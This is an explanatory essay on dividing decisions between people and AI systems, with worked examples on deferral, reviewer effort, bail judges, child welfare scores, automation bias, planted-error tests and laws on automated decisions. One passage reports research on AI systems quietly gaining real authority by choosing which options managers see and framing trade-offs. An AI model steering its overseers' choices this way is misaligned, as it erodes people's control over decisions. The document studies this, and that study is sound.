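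Software can gather Ruth's form, her medical notes and her conversations with the agent, because searching records is quick and people can check the results against the originals. Her children should add what isn't in the records, such as what she said after visiting her sister in a nursing home.

The doctors should estimate her chances of recovery, with help from a statistical tool if it has predicted well for similar patients. They should be careful with a very low estimate because of the selective labels problem. If hospitals usually withdraw life support from patients with low estimates, most of those patients die whatever their chances were, and the records make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

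Ruth's values should determine how good, and how likely, a recovery would have to be to justify weeks on a ventilator. Her children should estimate what she would decide without substituting their own judgement. The doctor can help by asking them what their mother would say if she were listening, instead of what they want the hospital to do.

The son and daughter should each write down an answer before reading the agent's, since some participants in Singapore changed their minds after reading a recommendation. If the agent's answer differs from theirs, they should look at the evidence behind it. They should give a lot of weight to a sentence in which Ruth said she could bear being unable to walk but not being unable to recognise her family. The agent's recommendation alone should count for little, because Sim and colleagues tested only CPR decisions, with fifteen people who could still speak.

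A doctor who has met a patient's family should be the one to give them bad news. She can notice when a relative has stopped listening and start again. Sympathy also seems to mean more to people when they believe it comes from a person.

The daughter should make the final choice, because Ruth chose her for this and she can explain the decision to her brother. Singapore law does not require doctors to follow a proxy's instructions about resuscitation. Where the law similarly leaves the final choice about a ventilator to doctors, the doctor should explain how she took Ruth's wishes into account. If Ruth had no family or friends, her conversations with the agent might be the best evidence of what she wanted, better than the guess of an official who had never met her. A named person should still make the decision, because someone has to check that evidence and answer for the result.

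The son may believe for years that his sister gave up too soon. A chatbot could help him understand why she made that decision, but only he can forgive her.

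## Dividing the work between person and machine

In Ruth's case, different people and programs did different parts of one decision. An organisation that decides thousands of similar cases can also divide the cases between people and machines, or have a person and a machine both look at every one.

### Matching the arrangement to the comparison

An organisation can narrow the choice by comparing how accurate its staff and the machine have been on each kind of past case. If the machine is more accurate on every kind, and the staff have no legitimate goal that the prediction leaves out, the machine should usually decide alone. If the staff are more accurate on every kind, and the machine's answers add no new information, the staff should decide without it. This assumes that it is acceptable for a machine to decide such cases, which accuracy cannot establish.

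Deferral makes sense when the person and the machine are better on different cases and somebody can tell in advance which cases those are. Advice makes sense when they have different information about the same case. For example, a doctor may have examined the patient, while the program has learned from a million scans. But advice helps only if the doctor can tell when to rely on the program over her own judgment.

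When a decision cannot wait, as in emergency braking, it makes sense to let the machine act first and give a person the power to override it. The person must be able to spot a mistake in time to correct it.

### Deferral on 1,000 cases

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims to accept or reject, 700 of them clear and 300 unclear. An experienced clerk is right on 80 per cent of each kind. A machine is right on 95 per cent of the clear claims but only 60 per cent of the unclear ones.

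| | Right on 700 clear claims | Right on 300 unclear claims | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk decides all | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Machine decides all | 665 | 180 | 845 |
| Machine decides clear claims, clerk decides unclear ones | 665 | 240 | 905 |

Splitting the work gets 60 more claims right than using the machine alone, even though the clerk is less accurate than the machine overall. But claims that are hard for the machine may be hard for the clerk too. If she gets only 70 per cent of the unclear claims right, or 210, the total number of correct decisions falls to 875. At 60 per cent the split is no better than the machine alone, and below that it is worse.

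In general, if the machine passes $n$ cases to a person, the gain over letting the machine decide everything is

$$n\,(h - m)$$

where $h$ and $m$ are the person's and the machine's accuracy on those $n$ cases. The clerk's average over all claims does not appear in the formula. An insurer that knows only her average should therefore test her on a sample of unclear claims before it adopts the split.

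The machine must also flag the right claims. If it sent 300 claims to the clerk at random, it would get about 592 of the other 700 right and the clerk would get 240 right. The total of about 832 is lower than the machine's score alone. If 200 of the 300 flagged claims were actually unclear, the total would be 870.

Many programs produce a probability with each answer, so the insurer can send the clerk every claim whose probability falls near the threshold. It can also compare two programs, as the kidney researchers did, and send her the claims they classify differently. Neither method catches a new type of fraud that looks like an ordinary claim, because both programs will give the same wrong answer, with probabilities far from the threshold.

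Deferral also changes the clerk's job. She can spend more than three times as long on each claim, but she no longer sees ordinary ones, and her skill may suffer.

The example counts every error equally. If wrongly rejecting a claim is much worse than wrongly paying one, the insurer could let the machine accept clear claims but send every proposed rejection to the clerk.

### When a better machine makes people try less

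So far the clerk's accuracy has been fixed. In the model by Athey and colleagues, a person's success depends on how hard they try, which depends on what the machine can do. The model has a principal, someone on whose behalf others act. Here the principal is a company with a post to fill, and a recruiter and a machine both look for candidates.

The recruiter and the company want slightly different people. The company's favourite candidate is worth $B$ to the company and $\beta b$ to the recruiter. The recruiter's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to the company and $b$ to her. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean the two sides' interests are closer. The recruiter identifies the candidates with probability $e$, which rises with her effort, and that effort reduces her payoff by $g(e)$. The machine finds the company's favourite with probability $E$ and otherwise returns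 nothing. If neither finds anyone, the post stays empty, which is worth zero.

If the recruiter has the final say, she appoints her own favourite when she has identified one and otherwise takes the machine's. The company's expected payoff is

$$e\alpha B + (1-e)EB$$

If the machine has the final say, the recruiter's choice matters only when the machine finds nobody, so the payoff is

$$EB + (1-E)e\alpha B$$

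The recruiter increases her effort $e$ until the burden of a little more equals the benefit to her. She reaches that point when $g'(e) = (1-\beta E)b$ if she makes the final decision, and when $g'(e) = (1-E)b$ if the machine does. She therefore works at least as hard when she has the final say, and in both cases she works less as the machine improves.

These figures are invented but follow the model's formulas. The company values its own favourite at 100 and the recruiter's at 90. The recruiter values the company's favourite half as much as her own ($\beta = 0.5$), and her costs are set so that she succeeds 80 per cent of the time without a machine.

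| How often the machine succeeds | Recruiter decides: her success rate | Recruiter decides: company's payoff | Machine decides: her success rate | Machine decides: company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 80% | 72.0 | – | – |
| 20% | 72% | 70.4 | 64% | 66.1 |
| 50% | 60% | 74.0 | 40% | 68.0 |
| 90% | 44% | 90.0 | 8% | 90.7 |

A machine that succeeds half the time helps the company if the recruiter has the final say but harms it if the machine does. The machine should take over only when it succeeds more than 87.5 per cent of the time. A machine that succeeds 20 per cent of the time lowers the payoff under both arrangements, even if it is free, because the recruiter makes less effort and the candidates the machine finds don't make up for it. A company may therefore rationally prefer a less reliable machine, or none. Athey and colleagues add that it may even prefer a biased one,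 because a recruiter who especially dislikes the machine's candidates will work harder to avoid accepting them.

This is a theory without data, and it leaves out other ways of motivating people, such as paying the recruiter for good candidates she found herself. Hiding the machine's candidate until she has finished would not be enough, because in the model she already searches before she sees it. She searches less hard because she knows she can fall back on the machine. This is a sensible calculation, unlike automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The model also assumes that when the machine fails, it returns nothing. A real one may confidently recommend a poor candidate, and then the recruiter's effort is worth more than the table suggests.

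A hospital could hardly justify to a patient choosing a worse scanner to keep its doctors alert. It is more practical to measure how well staff perform once they use the machine, because they may become less accurate than they were before.

### Formal and real authority

The recruiter has the same formal authority in every row where she decides, but her real authority varies. With the 50 per cent machine, she makes her own choice for 60 per cent of posts and accepts the machine's for 20 per cent, and the rest stay empty. With the 90 per cent machine, she makes her own choice for 44 per cent and accepts the machine's for about 50 per cent, so the machine determines more appointments than she does, even though she still signs them all.

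To measure how much a machine influences staff decisions, an organisation can have staff record their own answer before seeing the machine's in a random sample of cases, then count how often they change it. Counting how often staff agree with the machine does not measure its influence, since they may have reached the same answer independently.

Real authority can also pass to the company that built the machine. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) points out that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how it describes the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. In a process called alignment, vendors train language models towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm, and customers cannot undo that training by changing their instructions.

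Park tested models on 20 two-option business dilemmas to see whether a legitimate change in circumstances, such as a crisis, would reverse their recommendations. After alignment, a version of Meta's Llama was much less likely to change its recommendation than before. In other tasks, alignment changed which groups, such as customers or employees, the model put first.

Some of this rigidity is desirable, because a model that disregarded physical safety whenever a manager mentioned a crisis would be dangerous. The dilemmas were also invented. A manager can always reject a recommendation, but she cannot choose an option that never occurs to her, so she should list her own before reading the system's.

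### When advice improves decisions

Researchers have studied advice far more than deferral. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

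The combinations of people and AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. An organisation that only compares assisted staff with unassisted staff would see the improvement but could miss that the machine would have done better without them.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research team's experiments show both patterns with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

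| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. People who are poor at spotting fake reviews cannot tell which of the AI's answers to reject, so they reject too many correct ones. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both rows.

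Those experiments took place before or shortly after capable chatbots became common. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, which yielded 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations fell short of the better of person or AI by 0.35. This shortfall looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap. Both analyses may also overstate the shortfall, because choosing the better of two scores afterwards slightly favours whichever happened to be higher by chance.

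In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when the two had different sub-tasks. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division beforehand, and their average gain over the better of the two working alone, 0.22, could easily have been chance. The newer result is more encouraging, but it does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the studies also differed in their tasks and participants. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

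Letting staff freely override the machine suits tasks that they already do better than it does. When the machine is better, free overrides are likely to reduce accuracy, so the organisation should let the machine decide or allow overrides only when staff have relevant information that the machine lacks.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Averages also hide differences between the people who override algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges received a risk score and a recommendation, which they could override for any reason. Across 37,855 cases, they overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

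The economists compared a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to separate her leniency from her skill at forecasting. If she released 85 per cent of defendants, they asked how many of the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been rearrested.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, which raises the selective labels problem again. As in New York, the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the economists could plot misconduct against release rates across judges and extend the line to an imaginary judge who released everybody with a low enough score.

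They estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Across all the judges, misconduct among released defendants averaged 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the margin of error on that figure runs from roughly 40 to 97 per cent.

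Angelova and colleagues then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Both groups overrode about equally often and used the facts in the score in much the same way. They differed in how they used information that the score left out. Weaker judges were more likely to count the lack of a telephone number or an out-of-state address against a defendant, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They also set money bail more often, although the report did not cover what the defendant could afford.

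Stronger judges more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with the victim. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to race.

Weaker judges also reacted more strongly after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, they lowered their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 percentage points, while stronger judges barely changed theirs.

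The division into groups is rough because the estimates for individual judges were imprecise and the stronger group included some who may have done worse than the algorithm. These judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing. A judge who questions defendants at length may learn more that would justify overriding the algorithm.

Courts would do better to allow overrides only for reasons that have predicted outcomes in the past, such as an untreated addiction, than to cap the number of overrides, which would restrain good and bad judges alike. If a reason keeps proving useful, the designers can add it to the score. The results don't support giving everyone the same freedom to override. They also don't support reserving it for senior staff, because years of experience did not predict performance. A court with years of data could give more freedom to judges whose overrides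 have reduced misconduct, but it would need many cases per judge to separate skill from luck.

### A recommendation can shift the blame

The judges in that city received a prediction and a recommendation together. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effects of the two using a change in Kentucky law. Judges there could already find out whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The risk calculation stayed the same, so if recommendations influence judges only through the predictions behind them, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions.

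The recommendations did change judges' decisions. Decisions without money bail rose by about half among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this rise occurred because the law now required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased such decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, those just below the high-risk line. Decisions without money bail also became more common for defendants on minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk must already have been obvious.

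Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. As McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes, the public can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

$$p\,c_m > q\,c_d$$

Here $p$ is the chance of misconduct if the judge does not set money bail, $c_m$ is the blame the judge expects for that misconduct, $q$ is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and $c_d$ is the burden the judge thinks detaining him would impose.

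Suppose $q$ is 0.5, $c_d$ is 2 and $c_m$ is 10. The judge then sets money bail when the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If the legislature's recommendation halves the blame, $c_m$, to 5, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent risk is now released without money bail, although his estimated risk has not changed.

Blame is a plausible explanation, but Albright did not observe it directly. Judges may have respected the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason if they departed from the recommendation, and even a small inconvenience can change what people do. But this requirement can't have been much of an obstacle, because a judge could satisfy it by saying "flight risk" to a court officer by phone.

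The study measures how lenient judges became, not whether their decisions improved. But it shows that whoever turns scores into recommendations makes a value judgement with real effects. Kentucky's recommendation covered everyone with fewer than 14 points, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have matched the judges' existing leniency.

Recommending an action and letting staff override it if they state a reason therefore suits an organisation whose staff are too cautious because they fear blame for one kind of error. The people entitled to weigh that error against the other kind should set the recommendation, and they usually do not include a vendor. If the organisation also wants to discourage poor overrides, it must require a reason longer than two words.

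### Scores that caseworkers explained away

Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, received a risk score without a recommendation, and it had little effect. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided whether to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams discussed the report and formed a first view before looking at the score.

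When the score agreed with caseworkers, they accepted it without question. They ignored mid-range scores, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When the score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying it gave too much weight to a family's past. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, both toward looking into the family further.

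Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The score used past records but not the new report, so it could not reflect a fresh injury or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. But caseworkers who doubt a score only when it disagrees with them are not weighing it as evidence. The transcripts do not show what later happened to the children, so they are not enough to judge whether the teams were right.

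*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a different result from a larger trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County and gave supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for those at lower risk. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment, and there was no evidence that it widened racial disparities. The drop in reports does not prove that each placement was right, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that earlier reports concerned.

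The trials differed in too many ways to show why one score mattered more. One possible reason is timing, because asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the score protects their independence but also gives them a position to defend. Another possible reason is that nobody in Douglas County had said what a given score should lead to. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal, and those scoring 20 had a 35 per cent chance, but the teams never discussed which risk was high enough to justify an investigation.

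A county could set that threshold in advance and require a second discussion whenever a team wants to close a case above it. The team could still close the case by citing something in the new report that the score does not include, but not just by saying the score must be too high.

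## Making human review effective, and what the law requires

A county that lets caseworkers override a risk score relies on them to notice when the score is wrong. Many organisations rely on staff in this way, and a growing number of laws require it. Review improves decisions only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they add, which depends largely on how the organisation sets up their job.

### What a reviewer needs

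Suppose a city's software compares claims for housing benefit with tax and bank records and recommends paying or refusing each one. An officer must approve every recommendation. The software recommends refusing one man because his bank balance rose by 9,000 euros last month.

The money was an insurance payment for a flooded flat, as explained in a letter that the software never read. The officer can correct the mistake if she has the letter, but if she sees only the bank balance, she has the same evidence as the software and no good reason to overrule it.

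She also needs time to read the letter. If her manager expects thirty claims an hour, she has two minutes for each, including opening the file. And she needs to know the benefit rules and the software's weaknesses, such as treating every large deposit as income.

A reviewer's refusal must take effect. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who disputes a program's diagnosis. She has control only if the program lets her change the diagnosis and the hospital then acts on her version.

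Finally, disagreeing with the software must not be harder or riskier for the officer than agreeing. If she can accept its recommendation with one click but has to fill in a two-page form to override it, she will accept more often. She will also accept more often if her manager blames her for paying a fraudster against the software's advice but blames nobody when she follows the advice and a family loses its home.

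Writers on AI often call this kind of authority "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no agreed definition. They propose letting AI decide routine, low-risk matters, supervising it on moderate-risk ones, and leaving the final decision to people when the risk is high. The people in charge would still need evidence, time and the power to refuse, or their authority would be only formal.

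### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, affects skilled people too. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of these suggestions wrong.

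When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time, and the most experienced about 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced missed more than half of the planted mistakes. No patient's treatment depended on these readings, so radiologists might be more careful in a hospital, though they might also be more tired.

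In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight, and some had a computer that alerted them to events very reliably, but not perfectly. When the computer failed to give an alert, the people using it missed more events than those without a computer. Some also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

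Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Telling reviewers to be careful therefore achieves little. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, as the Douglas County caseworkers did when they explained away scores that contradicted them. An organisation cannot know in advance whether its reviewers will trust a machine too much or too little, so it has to measure what they do.

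### Review that protects the tool

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm. An agency can defend a poor tool by saying that an official checks every result, and the vendor can answer complaints by saying that its product only advises. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, partly because judges were free to disagree with them.

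Green would require the agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review and approve the agency's case. These requirements would have stopped the housing office from treating a two-minute check as a safeguard.

His argument means that an agency should not treat human review as a reason to accept a tool it would otherwise reject. Reviewers may still be useful. Judges in Dane County seem to have avoided some needless cash bail that they would have imposed by following the PSA, and an official who listens to a claimant may matter to that claimant even if she changes few decisions.

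The reviewer can also end up taking the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the reviewer shields the system and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. This differs from the responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame, because here the blame falls on the wrong person or too much of it falls on one person.

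A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits her description. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic movements, and relied on the operator to step in, although the software was not designed to alert the operator. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some blame. But Uber had asked her to watch a road for hours while the car nearly always drove itself, which people do badly.

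### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can plant mistakes in the cases it sends for review and see whether the reviewers catch them. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

The housing office could run the same kind of test. Suppose it first investigates a random sample of the software's recommendations in full and finds that 5 per cent are wrong. It could then choose 1,000 old claims that an appeal or investigation has already settled, and attach the right recommendation to 950 of them and the wrong one to 50. Mistakes should be as rare in the test as in real work because people who seldom find an error may stop looking for one.

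Over six months, the office mixes these claims in with the live ones. It tells the officers that some claims are tests, but not which ones, and makes sure no test decision reaches a claimant. For every claim, it records the recommendation, the officer's decision, her reason and the minutes she spent.

Suppose the officers correct 15 of the 50 wrong recommendations and wrongly change 38 of the 950 right ones. Then 35 of the software's mistakes remain and the officers add 38, so review raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 73.

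The override rate alone would have hidden this. The officers changed 53 recommendations in 1,000, which is close to the software's error rate. A manager who saw only those two figures might conclude that the officers were catching nearly every mistake.

Let $e$ be the machine's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and $f$ the share of its right answers that they wrongly change. For a yes-or-no decision, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

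$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f$$

Here the left side is 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.015, and the right side is 0.95 × 0.04, or 0.038. This condition is harder to satisfy when the machine is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that reviewers could wrongly change. With only 50 planted errors, the officers' true catch rate could plausibly lie between 19 and 44 per cent. Even at 44 per cent, they would correct 22 mistakes per 1,000 cases and add 38.

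The officers spent two minutes on each claim, or about 33 hours on all 1,000. The office could instead spend those hours on the 200 claims for which the software's confidence is lowest, at ten minutes each. Suppose those 200 include 30 of the 50 mistakes, and the officers now correct 24 of the 30 and wrongly change 5 of the other 170 claims.

| Arrangement | Software's mistakes left | Mistakes officers add | Total mistakes |
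|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Two minutes on each of 1,000 claims | 35 | 38 | 73 |
| Ten minutes on each of 200 claims | 26 | 5 | 31 |

The records can also help explain a poor result. If officers catch far more errors when they have ten minutes, they were short of time. If they catch errors that are visible in the file but miss those they would have needed a phone call to find, they lack information. If they privately tell a researcher that they approved recommendations that looked wrong, the office should find out what happens to people who override them.

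The office should count wrong refusals and wrong payments separately, because one may do more harm than the other. It should also treat the catch rate as optimistic, because officers who know about the test may be more alert than usual, and planted errors resemble mistakes that somebody has already discovered. If managers punish officers who miss planted errors, the officers will probably reject more recommendations to be safe, including correct ones.

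### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

None of the laws below requires such a test, although several depend on whether a person actually reviewed the decision or only signed it. The oldest is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a loan or a job can qualify.

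The ban does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that uses the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement keeps a decision outside the ban only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

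The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA disclosed little and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people would have had no effective way to challenge such scores, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated them and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain them.

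The court in effect considered how decisions are made in practice, not just who has the formal authority to make them. If a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, the score determines the outcome, even when a bank employee signs every refusal. The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. Useful evidence would include how often the bank lends to people whose scores fall below its usual limit.

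Police work and criminal prosecutions fall under a separate EU directive from 2016, not Article 22. The directive forbids solely automated decisions that seriously harm a person unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone, provided they tell the person, let the person respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin.

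The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. British law is therefore more explicit than the GDPR that token human approval does not count, but it also allows more solely automated decisions.

In practice, this means a human reviews the decision after it is made instead of before, and only for people who ask. That is a sensible use of staff time if most people who suffer a wrong decision notice it and complain. It works badly for someone who does not realise the machine made a mistake, or who loses a flat while waiting for a reply.

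### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also names automation bias and requires that the design enable overseers to remain aware of it. Parasuraman and Manzey's evidence suggests that awareness will do little to reduce this bias.

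Article 14 does not itself require a person to make each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

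The Act classifies systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk, so their makers must meet its standards. Under its preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

The Act bans using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The preamble's examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of residence and level of debt. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A tool that picked out a man for police attention only because of his debts and address would be illegal. A score for a defendant that also draws on the current charge and past convictions would more likely be high-risk than banned. A score sheet whose points people set by hand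 may fall outside the Act, since the Act covers systems that "infer" how to produce their output.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems have not started. They were due in August 2026, until the EU amended the Act that July through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national frameworks. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*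 (2026), although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities.

The same amendment weakened a duty that affects reviewers' competence. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee any particular level.

### India's draft rules for courts

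India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts in June 2026. They do not yet bind anyone, because each court's chief justice must set the date they take effect in that court. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the central rule, that "no judicial outcome shall be reached through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". Courts may use AI for work such as translation, transcription and legal research if they have written approval and officers verify the results.

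The draft goes further than the European rules on prediction. It prohibits risk scoring for flight risk, reoffending and bail, as well as AI assessments of whether a witness is credible. The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026) reports that no authority could later permit these uses under the regulations. Even a judge who reviewed scores carefully and often disagreed with them could not use them. The ban removes the risk of automation bias in bail decisions, but it also rules out any improvement like the one Kleinberg and colleagues estimated for New York.

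Financial Express' *Supreme Court’s AI framework explained* (2026) notes that judges and court staff could not excuse a wrong decision by blaming the software. This gives a judge with time to study the file a good incentive to check. But a court officer who had to verify hundreds of machine translations a day would be in a moral crumple zone, responsible for errors she had no real chance of finding.

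### California's rule on firing

California's governor signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

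A dismissed employee must receive written notice that the system was the primary basis for the decision and that a person reviewed it. The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data that the system used. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. If they bring a case and the evidence shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 for each violation, and the Commissioner or a prosecutor can also ask a court for punitive damages.

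A weakness of the law is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with "data that was collected or used to produce" it. If software recommends firing a warehouse worker for long pauses between scans, a manager could open the scanner log, see the pauses and confirm the recommendation without learning that the scanner was broken. The law also allows the use of work records or witness interviews, which would be more likely to reveal the fault, but an employer can choose the easier check.

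The law also does not define "primarily relies", so it is unclear when the check applies, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out. The law does not cover hiring or promotion. In 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill that covered both, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes a separate California measure for medicine, AB 1979, as barring hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

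### What each law counts as a human decision

The laws cover different decisions, but they can be compared by how each would apply to a reviewer who spends two minutes on a case and nearly always agrees with the machine.

| Law | Position in October 2026 | What makes the decision human | Would the two-minute signature do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Involvement by someone able to change the result | Probably not, especially after SCHUFA |
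| UK Act of 2025 | In force | "Meaningful" human involvement | Probably not, but the machine may often decide alone if safeguards exist |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | No general test for each decision; people must be able to oversee the system | Possibly, if the system and the staff meet the standards |
| India's draft court rules | Not yet binding | A judge's independent evaluation | No, and no amount of review would permit a bail risk score |
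| California SB 947 | Starts July 2027 | Corroboration by a person, if the employer relies mainly on the machine | Possibly, because the machine's own data can serve as corroboration |

Most of these laws specify what reviewers must do or be able to do, but not how well they must do it. A regulator could close much of this gap by asking organisations for the results of a planted-error test. An employer whose reviewers catch 5 per cent of the planted errors would struggle to argue that their involvement is meaningful.

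### Tests from administrative law

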